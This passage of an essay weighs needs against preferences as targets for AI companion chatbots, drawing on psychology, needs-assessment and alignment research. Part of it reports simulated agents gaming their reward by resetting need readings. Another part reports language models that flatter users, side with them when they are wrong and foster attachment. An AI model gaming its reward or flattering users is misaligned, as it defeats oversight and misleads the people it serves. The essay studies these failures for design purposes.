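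The processes can separate when an activity provides the experience without removing the lack. *A Two-Process View of Facebook Use and Relatedness Need-Satisfaction* (Sheldon, Abad and Hinsch, 2011) reports that people who used Facebook more felt both more connected to others and more disconnected. Its explanation is that disconnected people turned to Facebook to cope, and that using it gave them some feeling of connection. The researchers then had participants give up Facebook for 48 hours. Feelings of connection fell, as expected if Facebook had been supplying them, but feelings of disconnection did not change on average. Participants who did become more disconnected used Facebook more once they were allowed back.

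So heavy use of a product can be a sign both that people lack something and that they are getting some of it. Developers can't distinguish the two from usage figures alone. The participants used Facebook as it was around 2010, and a companion chatbot may well work differently. But a developer could run the same kind of test by measuring connection and disconnection separately and seeing how each changes when people take a break.

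### Whether the same needs matter everywhere

In *What Is Satisfying About Satisfying Events?* (2001), Sheldon and three colleagues compared ten candidate needs: autonomy, competence, relatedness, self-esteem, self-actualisation, security, physical thriving, pleasure, money and popularity. According to Scientific American's *Dissecting Happiness*, American college students recalled the most satisfying event of the past week, month or semester and rated how far it had involved each kind of experience. Autonomy, competence, relatedness and self-esteem ranked highest. A South Korean group showed a broadly similar pattern, while self-actualisation scored lower.

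The students in the third study also described their most unsatisfying event of the semester. They reported lacking the same four things, and security too. Maslow would predict this pattern for a deficiency need, since people notice safety mainly when they don't have it. The pattern also fits the view that security is a substitute for other needs, because the students lacked those as well.

Self-esteem is harder for self-determination theorists to explain, because they leave it off their list of needs even though it did as well in the ratings as their own three. Ryan and Brown, in *Why We Don't Need Self-Esteem* (2003), argue that people become preoccupied with their own worth when others' love depends on how they perform. That may be true, but it is an argument from theory, and a researcher who went by the ratings alone would have listed self-esteem as a fourth need.

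Beiwen Chen and colleagues (2015) tested universality more directly in *Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction, Need Frustration, and Need Strength Across Four Cultures*. Their main study had 1,051 participants in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States, with an average age of 20. After checking that their questionnaire measured the same things in all four countries, they found that satisfaction of each need independently predicted well-being, and frustration of each independently predicted ill-being. These effects were statistically equivalent across countries.

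They also asked how much participants wanted each need met. Those who cared little about autonomy, for instance, seemed to benefit from it as much as those who cared a great deal. If so, this is good evidence for separating needs from wants, and a reason for developers not to treat a user's indifference as proof that nothing is missing. Still, the participants were young adults from four countries, and many of them probably had more in common with one another than with older generations, so the result may not apply to everyone.

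Larger reviews reach similar conclusions. A 2018 meta-analysis by Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda combined studies from the United States and East Asia, and found no significant difference between the two in how strongly autonomy was linked to well-being. Van den Broeck and colleagues (2016) pooled 99 studies of employees and found that each of the three needs correlated with higher well-being and lower ill-being. Each need also usually helped predict these outcomes after accounting for the other two.

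Almost all of this evidence comes from questionnaires, and people in a good mood may answer more positively about both their needs and their lives, so researchers have also tried other kinds of measurement. In one brain-imaging study that Vansteenkiste and colleagues report, people who felt their needs were better satisfied tended to have more grey matter in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward. This is another correlation, and we would expect feelings to have some counterpart in the brain.

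Experiments are a better answer, because researchers change people's circumstances and observe what follows. Howard and colleagues describe randomised studies in South Korean secondary schools, where researchers trained some teachers to support their students' autonomy. Bullying fell in those teachers' classrooms, and bystanders became more willing to defend victims. The studies show that supporting autonomy can help students even in a country where critics might have expected it to matter less, but they do not establish that students need this support to do well.

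### Testing whether the needs are necessary

Most studies of the three needs use regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes on average when something else changes. Regression allows one factor to make up for another, so a worker with plenty of autonomy and no friends could still have a high predicted score. Yet Deci and Ryan say flourishing requires all three needs to be met, and that "one or two are not enough". Testing this claim requires looking for people who flourish with one of the needs unmet.

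Ding and Kuvaas (2025), in *Exploring the Necessary Roles of Basic Psychological Needs at Work*, looked for such people with necessary condition analysis, a method that Jan Dul introduced in 2016. An analyst plots everyone's score for a need along the horizontal axis and their score for an outcome, such as energy at work, up the vertical one. If low autonomy rules out high energy, nobody will appear in the upper-left corner. The analyst draws a "ceiling" along the top of the data and calculates the effect size:

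d = empty area above the ceiling ÷ total area in which scores could fall

Olafsen and Marescaux (2026), who used the same method, explain the effect size d with two scales from 1 to 7. If nobody with an autonomy score below 3 has an engagement score above 4, and nobody with an autonomy score below 5 has one above 6, the empty area is (2 × 3) + (2 × 1) = 8. The total area is 6 × 6 = 36, so d is 8/36, or about 0.22. Dul suggests treating 0.1 as the smallest effect that matters in practice.

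The method resembles Fletcher's analysis of the verb "needs", but it covers the people in a sample rather than every relevant possibility. It differs from Judea Pearl's probability of necessity, which concerns what would have happened to someone if circumstances had been different.

Ding and Kuvaas applied it to two groups of full-time employees. The 550 in Germany answered every question at once. The 417 in Britain and the United States answered questions about their needs first and about the outcomes two weeks later. The outcomes were intrinsic motivation, identified regulation (working because one thinks the work is important), life satisfaction, and vigour at work. The table gives d for the German group first.

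| Outcome | Autonomy | Competence | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | 0.23; 0.21 | 0.21; 0.45 | 0.19; 0.12 |
| Identified regulation | 0.06; 0.12 | 0.13; 0.37 | 0.06; 0.07 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.11; 0.08 | 0.12; 0.29 | 0.11; 0.11 |
| Vigour at work | 0.27; 0.26 | 0.25; 0.44 | 0.28; 0.16 |

Of these 24 effects, all but one (autonomy and identified regulation in Germany) were statistically significant. Ding and Kuvaas concluded that the results largely support the claim that the needs are necessary, especially for intrinsic motivation and vigour. Unmet needs at work limited life satisfaction less strongly, which makes sense because people also have lives outside work.

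They also estimated how well each need must be satisfied for a given outcome. Nobody in the German sample reached the top score for intrinsic motivation with less than 3 out of 5 for autonomy, 3.5 for competence and 3 for relatedness. In the British and American sample, the minimum for relatedness was only 2, which is on the "disagree" side of the scale, so some people apparently reached the top motivation score without feeling much connection to their colleagues. These minimums are therefore much weaker than a requirement that people's needs be well satisfied.

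The results also depend on leaving out a few people. Ding and Kuvaas removed up to 1 per cent of a sample as outliers when doing so changed an effect by at least a fifth, though they also report the original figures. In the German sample, removing three people raised the effect of competence on intrinsic motivation from 0.03, which was not significant, to 0.21. Across all 24 effects, removing outliers raised the number that were significant from 16 to 23. They defend this by arguing that necessity in social life allows a few exceptions. That is reasonable in general, and some of the outliers may have ticked the wrong box. But a person who thrives without something is evidence against its being necessary, so it is risky to discard such cases because they are unusual.

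Other researchers doubt that the method detects necessity at all. A positive correlation alone tends to leave the upper-left corner of the plot empty, because the points slope upwards from left to right. *Questionable necessity effects of basic psychological needs at work*, a reply to Ding and Kuvaas, reports that their effects were not significantly stronger than the correlations alone would produce. Ding and Kuvaas's significance test does not rule this out, because it shuffles the scores 10,000 times to pair each person's need score with a random outcome, which removes the correlation along with any necessity. A significant result therefore shows only that the need and the outcome are related in some way, which researchers already knew. *Adding some rigor to Necessary Condition Analysis*, a critique of the method, examined 25 published effects and found that correlation could account for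 20 of them.

Feraco (2026), in *The Bare Necessities of NCA*, used simulated data to show how much the answer depends on measurement. With the underlying relationship held constant, changing a questionnaire from four response options to seven roughly doubled the average effect, from 0.080 to 0.165. Larger samples produced smaller effects, because they are more likely to include someone in the otherwise empty corner of the scatterplot.

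*Chapter 6 NCA's statistics*, from a guide to the method, offers a partial defence with a simulation in which a necessary condition itself produces a correlation. If that happened here, it would be a mistake to subtract the correlation and treat only what remains as evidence of necessity. But the empty corner still has two possible explanations, and the survey data are not enough to choose between them. Ding and Kuvaas accept that their studies cannot establish causes, and suggest experiments that reduce a supposed necessity and check whether the outcome becomes unreachable. Such experiments on these needs would be hard to run ethically for more than a short time.

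Even without these objections, Olafsen and Marescaux's results were more uneven. They studied 494 British and American workers, 604 employees of two Norwegian organisations, and 299 Norwegian dental hygienists, 167 of whom answered again six months later. They counted a condition as necessary only if two ways of drawing the ceiling agreed. Across seven tests of well-being, autonomy satisfaction was necessary in three, competence satisfaction in two and relatedness satisfaction in one. The most consistent result was that, in six of the seven tests, people reached high well-being only if their sense of competence was not being frustrated.

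They suggest that people may get their closest relationships outside work, and that the Norwegian samples included too few unhappy employees for the method to detect much. Both explanations are plausible, but the studies so far support a weaker claim than the one in the definition. Autonomy, competence and relatedness are good for people in many different places, and frustrating them is often associated with harm. It is still unclear whether anyone can flourish without one of them.

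### What a designer would write for the widower

Deci and Ryan's theory would lead a designer to ask about the widower's experience, where Doyal and Gough would look first at his health and his capacity to act. The specification might include these points:

- Autonomy: he should feel that he chooses to talk to the chatbot each night. If he keeps meaning to stop and can't, or if messages about how much it will miss him make him feel guilty for leaving, the system is frustrating this need.
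- Competence: if his wife did the cooking and paid the bills, the chatbot should help him learn to do these things when he wants to, without making him feel useless.
- Relatedness: he should feel close to other people and feel that he matters to them. The system must not present itself as a reason to see them less.
- Measurement: ask about satisfaction and frustration separately, and ask again over several months. Record feelings of connection separately from loneliness, because the chatbot might increase the first without reducing the second.

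The designer could adapt existing questionnaires, including those of METUX, a model that applies self-determination theory to technology. However, a person's request may not reflect the underlying need. Maslow observed that someone who thinks he is hungry may be looking for comfort. Similarly, a man who asks for three more hours of conversation may want sleep or his wife's company.

Self-actualisation would probably not appear in the specification, because nobody could say how much of it the widower must have. He may one day want to write about his marriage or take up the piano, and the chatbot could help. But Maslow would not expect self-actualisation to be his main concern so soon after a death.

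If the questions about relatedness ask only whether the user feels warmth and care, he could get a perfect score by talking to a convincing chatbot while seeing nobody from one week to the next. Vansteenkiste and colleagues define relatedness as a need that people meet by connecting with others and feeling significant to them. The designer should therefore ask him about particular people: whom he has spoken to this week, and whether any of them would notice if he stopped calling.

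## Needs as gaps between present and required states

On a gap account, a need is the difference between a required level and the present level. If a widower should speak to four people he knows each week and he speaks to one, the gap is three people. A designer who asks him whom he has spoken to this week can measure the present level, but still has to decide what level is required.

Roger Kaufman turned this subtraction into a planning method. He defined a need as a gap in results. Needs assessment means finding such gaps and ranking them before choosing a solution. In TD Magazine's *An Interview with Roger Kaufman* (2013), he recalls scribbling his definition of a need on a napkin in the 1960s, after Bob Corrigan of Litton Industries mentioned that the question of how to demonstrate needs kept coming up in government contracts. According to EBSCO, people have since adapted his model for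 school districts, city governments, job searches and self-improvement.

### Why only results count

Kaufman and Stakenas (1981), in *Needs Assessment and Holistic Planning*, illustrate the definition with a school. The school may have too little money for reading books, which is a gap in resources. Its teaching materials may be too difficult for some pupils, which is a gap in methods. Some of its graduates may read too poorly to get and keep a job, which is a gap in results. Kaufman and Stakenas count only the gap in results as a need and call the others "quasi-needs" at best.

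They define a need as a gap to avoid choosing a solution too early. Teachers who say that pupils need a reading programme have already chosen one, and may find out later that it did not close the gap. The teachers may also have misjudged the problem. If pupils read badly because they see little worth reading, a new programme could leave the cause untouched. Kaufman therefore dislikes "need" as a verb. Psychotherapists told him that clients who say "I need her" have limited themselves to one option without noticing.

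Kaufman looks for gaps at three levels, which he later named micro (an individual or small group), macro (what an organisation delivers to the outside world) and mega (society). For a school, the required results might be a pupil passing a course, the school producing qualified graduates, and those graduates supporting themselves. He wants planners to start with society and work back, because a school could meet all its own targets and still produce people who cannot find work.

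The standard at the level of society is "minimal self-sufficiency". In economic terms, people are self-sufficient when their income at least covers their spending. Kaufman and Stakenas suggest indicators such as keeping a job, having a good credit rating and not having to rely on food stamps. They also include the ability to use information and maintain good relationships. They expect the level to differ between a farming society and an industrial one. They respond to critics who find the standard too narrow by saying that it is only a minimum, and that art appreciation and critical thinking mean more to people who can support themselves.

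That seems a reasonable aim for a school, but it is a poor general test of need. Some severely disabled people will always spend more than they earn, so they would fall short on income however well others cared for them. Kaufman and Stakenas also concede that no data clearly link what schools do to how their graduates fare in society, so a planner who works back from society has to guess at some of the steps.

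### The dispute with Scriven and Roth

Michael Scriven, a philosopher who helped to found the study of evaluation, and Jane Roth published a rival account in 1978. It differed partly in how high it set the required level. Scriven and Roth defined a need as the gap between the actual and the satisfactory. If "what should be" meant the ideal, almost everyone would have enormous needs. Suppose 100 is a perfect reading score and 60 is satisfactory. A pupil who scores 70 is 30 points short of the ideal but has no need on their account, while a pupil who scores 50 has a need of 10.

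Kaufman is closer to Scriven and Roth than their dispute suggests, because his standard of minimal self-sufficiency is a satisfactory level, not an ideal one. He and Stakenas object mainly that Scriven and Roth look for the standard inside the school rather than in the society it serves.

They disagree more deeply about whether a treatment can itself be needed. Scriven and Roth recognised both "performance needs", such as a pupil's shortfall in reading, and "treatment needs", such as the lessons that would remedy it. Scriven kept the distinction for decades, and still told evaluators to separate the two in *Key Evaluation Checklist* (2004). Kaufman and Stakenas reply that this leaves people unsure whether a "need" is a gap or a way of closing one. Ryan Watkins, writing on ExpertClick (2018), goes further and argues that one result can be necessary for another, but that no activity is ever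 necessary because there are always alternatives.

Kaufman's rule that only gaps in results count as needs is too strong. A type 1 diabetic has no alternative to insulin. Kaufman could say that the diabetic needs a safe blood sugar level and that insulin is the only means to it. But if the local pharmacy runs out, he would have to call the shortage a gap in resources, and so at best a quasi-need, even though people's lives depend on insulin. Scriven and Roth describe such cases better. Kaufman's rule is still good advice for the start of a project, when few people have checked the alternatives. A designer can combine the two approaches by writing down the missing result first and adding a treatment need, such as insulin, only when there is evidence that nothing else would work. There is rarely such evidence for a reading programme.

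### Drive as a distance

The gap account also has a mathematical form, which comes from research on hunger and thirst. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal state as a list of levels, such as glucose and body temperature. Each level has a set point, the value at which the body works best. The animal's "drive" D is its distance from all the set points together:

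D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H is the whole internal state, hᵢ is the present level of variable i, and hᵢ* is its set point. The numbers n and m control how fast the drive grows as the levels move away from their set points. If an outcome changes the state by K, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Setting both n and m to 2 gives straight-line distance. Suppose food and water each have a set point of 50, and an animal has 44 units of food and 42 of water. It is 6 units short of food and 8 units short of water, so its drive is √(6² + 8²) = 10. The table shows what different outcomes are worth to this animal and to others in different states.

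| Shortfall at the start | Outcome | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food 6, water 8 | 8 units of water | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Food 6, water 8 | 6 units of food | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Food 0, water 8 | 8 units of water | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Food 6, water 0 | 8 units of water | 6 | 10 | −4 |

The same drink is worth 8 to an animal that is only thirsty and 4 to one that is also hungry. This matches evidence that a pressing need makes animals less interested in satisfying other needs. Water is worth −4 to an animal that has had enough, because drinking more takes it past the set point. Kaufman and Stakenas note in a footnote that a discrepancy model need not be a deficit model. Overshooting is one example, since an excess is also a gap between the present and required levels.

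Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this kind of reward will also keep as close as possible to its set points. They assume that the animal discounts the future, so that each step further away multiplies a reward by γ, a number below 1. If D₀ is the drive at the start and the animal ends at its set points, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

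The last bracket is the total discounted deviation. Since D₀ is fixed, the reward can increase only if the deviation falls. For example, suppose one animal's drive falls from 10 straight to 0, while another's rises from 10 to 20 and then falls to 0. If γ is 0.9, the first earns 10 and the second earns −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8. Without discounting, both would earn 10, so nearly starving before eating would count as no worse than eating at once.

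The proof assumes that the animal correctly estimates what an outcome will do for it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals judge food by taste, before digestion has any effect. This would explain why they seek out saccharin, which has no calories, and why thirsty animals did not learn to peck a key that sent water straight into their stomachs. Saccharin resembles what Max-Neef and colleagues call a pseudo-satisfier.

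Very tasty food can cause a different error. Keramati and Gutkin model its taste as a bonus T that an animal receives however full it is. When they measure drive as the squared distance from a single set point, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/2K, so the animal keeps eating after it has had enough. A product that is pleasant to use whether or not it helps might have a similar effect on people.

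### The appeal for engineers

An engineer can measure a gap, reduce it and check it again later. A required level, like Doyal and Gough's "minopt", also gives the engineer a stopping point. The method works for organisations too, because they can have gaps without having feelings such as loneliness or competence. For example, a hospital has a gap if it discharges patients who are still too ill to manage at home. A World Bank guide to needs assessment covers tools for collecting information, including interviews, focus groups and task analysis, and tools for making decisions, including pair-wise comparison and fault trees.

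Measuring a need is complicated because people have to choose what to measure. *A Typology of Needs Assessment Definitions in Adult Education* (Scissons, 1982) separates three elements of a learner's need: the learner's competence, the relevance of the material, and the learner's motivation. In a study at a business, estimates of what people needed to learn differed significantly depending on which elements were used.

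A further danger arises when an AI system can affect the measurement. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained simulated agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned rewards for relieving three artificial needs, and some had an extra action that reset those needs to zero. Agents with the reset action learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

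On every layout Metoyer checked, an agent could earn more reward by completing the task than by resetting. Reward from relief can never exceed the agent's drive at the start, which here was 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and completing the task could earn more than that. The standard learning algorithm still failed to learn this, though a penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in every run of a later experiment. These were small agents in a grid world, so the numbers don't apply to chatbots. But the results are a good reason not to let a system control the readings that determine its own reward, even when that reward is capped.

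### Large gaps that do not matter

A keen amateur may be a thousand rating points below a chess grandmaster, and a patient with a fever may be only three degrees above normal, but the patient's gap matters far more. The size of a gap depends on the units, and even in the same units it may be a poor measure of harm.

Kaufman ranks needs by comparing the cost of closing each gap with the cost of ignoring it. Ignoring the amateur's gap has almost no consequences. This approach is sensible, but it makes the ranking depend on a judgment about consequences, which subtracting the present state from the required one does not provide.

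Practitioners seem to have reached a similar view. Foster and Southard (1988), in *Criteria for Setting Needs Priorities*, surveyed school board members, administrators, principals and teachers who had taken part in needs assessments in 12 Florida districts. All 12 districts had ranked needs partly by the size of the gap. Yet when 108 respondents rated nine possible criteria, only 58 per cent called gap size highly important, which put it eighth. For both the chance that a solution would work and the feasibility of providing one, the figure was 82 per cent.

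Many respondents did not trust the numbers. Foster and Southard point out that people often set the required level arbitrarily, that measurements of the present level contain errors, and that the difference between two scores tends to be less reliable than either score. Suppose both scores have a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80 per cent of their variation is real, and they have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5. The standard formula then gives the difference a reliability of (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Small differences between gaps may therefore be mostly noise, so gaps are safer for finding possible needs than for deciding which to meet first.

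### Needs that people have already met

On this account, people no longer need what they already have, so a planner who follows it can make bad decisions. For example, if a school's free lunches have ended hunger among its pupils, a planner who funds only gaps would find none and might cancel the lunches. The pupils would then be hungry again within days.

Scriven avoids this mistake by asking evaluators to distinguish met needs from unmet ones, which assumes that a met need is still a need. Kaufman could appeal to the cost of ignoring a need, or point out that he and Stakenas ask planners to consider future as well as current requirements. But he would still have to explain how a planner whose list contains only present gaps would notice the lunches.

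Keramati and Gutkin's work suggests that animals can learn to respond to a gap before it appears. In an experiment they discuss, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, and each injection was preceded by a cue. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in response to the cue. In Keramati and Gutkin's model this is the best policy because it reduces the total deviation from normal temperature over time.

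A planner can likewise compare the required level with the level people would reach without the support. The school lunches then meet a need even when nobody is hungry. This revision keeps the gap account workable but brings it close to the idea of a categorical need, because the test becomes whether people would fall below the required level without the support.

### Growth without an end point

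Unlike Maslow's deficiency needs, growth may have no level that counts as enough. A planner can set "what should be" above a level that is already adequate, which may be another reason why Kaufman and Stakenas deny that every discrepancy is a deficit. If the target keeps rising, the gap can stay the same even as a person improves. For example, a pianist who plays at level 3 and hopes to reach 5 has a gap of 2, and she still has a gap of 2 if she later plays at level 8 and hopes to reach 10.

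Researchers have proposed models in which set points move. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an "allostatic" model, in which the body adjusts the set point as conditions change. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that a set point that shifts with experience could also explain drug tolerance, as the level a user regards as normal rises. The pianist's rising ambition and a drug user's rising dose would look much the same in the equations, so someone has to decide which of the two is growth on grounds other than the size of the gap.

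A planner could instead ask what people must have in order to grow, such as a teacher and time to practise. Kaufman could not take this approach, because he would classify these as resources and methods rather than needs. It seems better to apply the gap account only to needs with a level that counts as enough, and to treat open-ended growth as an aim. The pianist can still set a goal for the year, and a system can help her reach it, but she will not be in need if she falls short.

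### The widower's gaps

Using a gap account, a designer would begin with a table. The figures here are invented.

| Result | Required | Now | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep each night | 7 hours | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| Proper meals each day | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Friends and relatives he speaks to each week | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Bills paid on time | All | All | None |

The table has no row for conversation with the chatbot, because that is a method. The widower's request for three more hours is a proposed solution, and the designer would want to know which gap it is supposed to close. It might well widen the gap in his sleep. The designer would then add some instructions:

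- Start with sleep. Losing it does a lot of harm, and ending the conversation earlier costs little.
- Keep the bills in the table. His daughter pays them for now, and a gap would open if she stopped.
- Do not let the chatbot produce the figures by which the designer judges it. Ask him about his week at a time when he is not using it, and ask his daughter too if he agrees.
- When he reaches a required level, stop trying to raise it, but keep checking.

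Economic self-sufficiency would be the wrong standard for the widower, because a man with a good pension could meet it without speaking to anyone. Company is again the hardest need to specify. Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory applies only to rewards that the body regulates, and that extending it to social rewards remains a challenge. Even with a set point for company, the chatbot would have trouble judging his present level. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), some simulated agents receive their partner's internal state directly as an input. The chatbot has only the widower's messages, which may sound cheerful even when he is lonely.

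The required number of people is also a guess. The designer could ask how many people he spoke to in an ordinary week before his wife died. If he says he spoke to two and that was plenty, four is probably too high. But he also had his wife to talk to then, so two may no longer be enough.

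## The case for serving preferences instead of needs

Someone who thinks AI should serve preferences would say the designer should never have set the widower a target of four people a week. The widower knows better than anyone how lonely he is and what he would give up to be less lonely. If he ranks another hour of conversation above an hour of sleep, a designer should have a very good reason for overruling him.

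Serving preferences is attractive partly for practical reasons. People's choices give a developer some evidence of what they prefer, while nobody can look up how much company a seventy-year-old needs. Choices also show which preferences matter more to people, because they reveal what people will give up to get something else, whereas a list of needs usually leaves someone else to decide which needs matter most.

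The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the philosopher James Griffin (1986) in which a group of scholars must choose between a library extension and exercise equipment. The equipment would improve their health, so it has some claim to be a need. The extension matters only to people with scholarly aims, so it meets only an informed desire, one that people have when they understand the relevant facts. The scholars prefer the extension, and Griffin thinks it would be odd to say that anyone ought to give them the equipment instead. Their own well-being is at stake, so they should decide how much their health counts against everything else they care about.

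A defender of needs can reply that exercise equipment is not a vital need in Wiggins's sense, because the scholars could go for a walk. If one of them were diabetic and the choice were between the library and insulin, the insulin would clearly come first. But the diabetic scholar would almost certainly choose the insulin too. Hardly anyone would choose to go without something if they understood that the result would be disastrous, so a system that served informed preferences would rarely miss a grave need. This makes informed preferences a serious rival to needs, and it fits well with Barry's view that needs only derive from ends.

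No single kind of preference has all these advantages. Developers can observe what people choose, but people choose badly when they are tired or misled. Informed preferences are a better guide to what is good for people, but nobody can directly observe what a person would prefer if they knew more. IEAI (2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, notes that the literature distinguishes types of preference by how far they reflect people's needs.

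### How comparisons become a target

Most developers work with observed choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer assumes that each answer has some value to the rater, and that raters usually pick the more valuable one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common formula for this, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality:

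P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability of choosing c, E[U(c)] is the value the rater can expect from it, and β measures how reliably raters choose what is more valuable to them. If two answers differ in value by 1 and β is 1, raters pick the better one about 73 per cent of the time. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if β is 5, they pick the better one about 99 per cent of the time.

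Training uses this calculation in reverse. If raters choose a flattering answer over a blunt one 73 per cent of the time, the developer infers that the flattering answer is worth 1 more, and adjusts the model to produce answers with higher values. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, learns from the same kind of comparison without a separate model of these values.

The formula gives the same probabilities if β and U both change sign. The 73 per cent could therefore come from people who like flattery and usually choose what they like, or from people who dislike it and usually choose wrongly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring the simpler explanation does not settle which is true. Nobody seriously thinks people mostly choose the opposite of what they prefer. But a developer must assume something about how well people choose to infer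 preferences from their choices, and that assumption is doubtful for a grieving man at one in the morning.

### Objections to preferences as a target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the dominant approach to alignment "preferentist". It holds that people act, roughly, to satisfy their preferences and that being rational means maximising expected utility. It also holds that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves or, if it serves many people, their preferences in aggregate.

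They criticise each of these. People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones, such as giving losses more weight than equal gains. A single scale of value only works if people can rank any two things, but someone may have no settled view on whether a friendship matters more than a career. Expected utility theory describes how to pursue preferences consistently, but doesn't cover how to decide which preferences are acceptable.

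For a designer, the most serious problem is that preferences change and conflict. At one in the morning the widower prefers to keep talking, and at breakfast he wishes he had gone to bed. Both preferences are his, so instructing the system to satisfy his preferences doesn't settle which one it should serve.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct their preferences from reasons and values. They want developers to aim for standards suited to a system's social role, such as those of a good assistant, and everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate those standards. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose aligning institutions as well as AI with "thick models of value".

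These objections do not establish that AI should serve needs. A doctor's role includes attending to patients' needs, while a waiter mostly brings people what they order, and someone still has to decide which role a companion chatbot should resemble. A defender of preferences could add that people will negotiate these standards partly based on their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim a decisive argument on any one point.

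### What 94 alignment papers aim at

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, checked how common the approach is. They began with four papers, each with more than 1,000 citations, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They kept 94 after discarding those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two of the co-authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

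They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, although 90 per cent treated values as measurable. Preferences stood in for values in 82 per cent of the papers, and principles did so in only 9 per cent. In 87 per cent, researchers used some form of utility maximisation, and in 91 per cent they did not say whose values they meant.

The readers agreed about 85 per cent of the time on average, but less often on some questions, such as whether a paper defined values (75 per cent). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.22 out of a possible 1 on that question. Kappa can be misleadingly low when most answers are the same, and a version that adjusts for this gave 0.50. The figure for preferences is more reliable, with 86 per cent agreement and an adjusted score of 0.71.

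The choice of starting papers matters more. At least three of the four are about training models on human feedback, so the papers that cite them were likely to use preferences. The review is good evidence about that large and influential part of alignment research up to 2024, but weaker evidence about the whole field. It also covers how researchers treat values, not needs.

### When people like what does not help them

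An AI system is sycophantic if it flatters people or agrees with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models 11,587 prompts and counted how often the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models endorsed these actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Some of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In 2,000 cases where the forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models took the user's side 51 per cent of the time.

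Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or challenged it. Participants who talked to the endorsing model became about 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers about 9 per cent higher, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute, and their willingness to make amends fell further, by 28 and 21 per cent.

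The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from the challenging model persuading people to apologise. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had already judged the participant to be in the wrong, but nobody had judged the real disputes. An apology also benefits the other person, perhaps more than the one who makes it. The experiments therefore show that people can prefer advice that clouds their judgment, but provide weaker evidence that this advice leaves them worse off. The models included GPT-4o and other older ones, so the rates of flattery may have changed since.

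Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured benefit more directly. They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking". A relationship-seeking model joked, simulated emotion and disclosed more about itself over time. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal or political topics, also assigned at random.

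The table compares people who used relationship-seeking versions with people who used relationship-avoiding ones. The first five rows are in points out of 100, and the last two are in standard deviations (SD).

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2 (not significant) |
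| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

The relationship-seeking versions lost most of their advantage because people tired of them and came to like the colder ones more. Over the same weeks, sadness at the end of conversations grew, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. About 23 per cent of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations also cover personal matters. A larger group, 45 per cent, came to both like the AI more and want it more.

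So people came to want something that did them no measurable good. The trial found little sign that the friendlier versions harmed them, though people who discussed personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics. The trial also studied ten minutes of use a day in a sample of the general population, so its results may not apply to a bereaved man's three hours a night.

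*Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people who had talked to an AI for 20 minutes reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Their well-being did not improve, according to *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026).

### What a defender of informed preferences can answer

A defender of serving preferences can accept these results and point out that the participants were poorly informed. Someone who knew that flattery would make them less likely to make up with their sister might choose the blunter model. People also don't accept everything an AI tells them. *Tailored to you* describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which few participants adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

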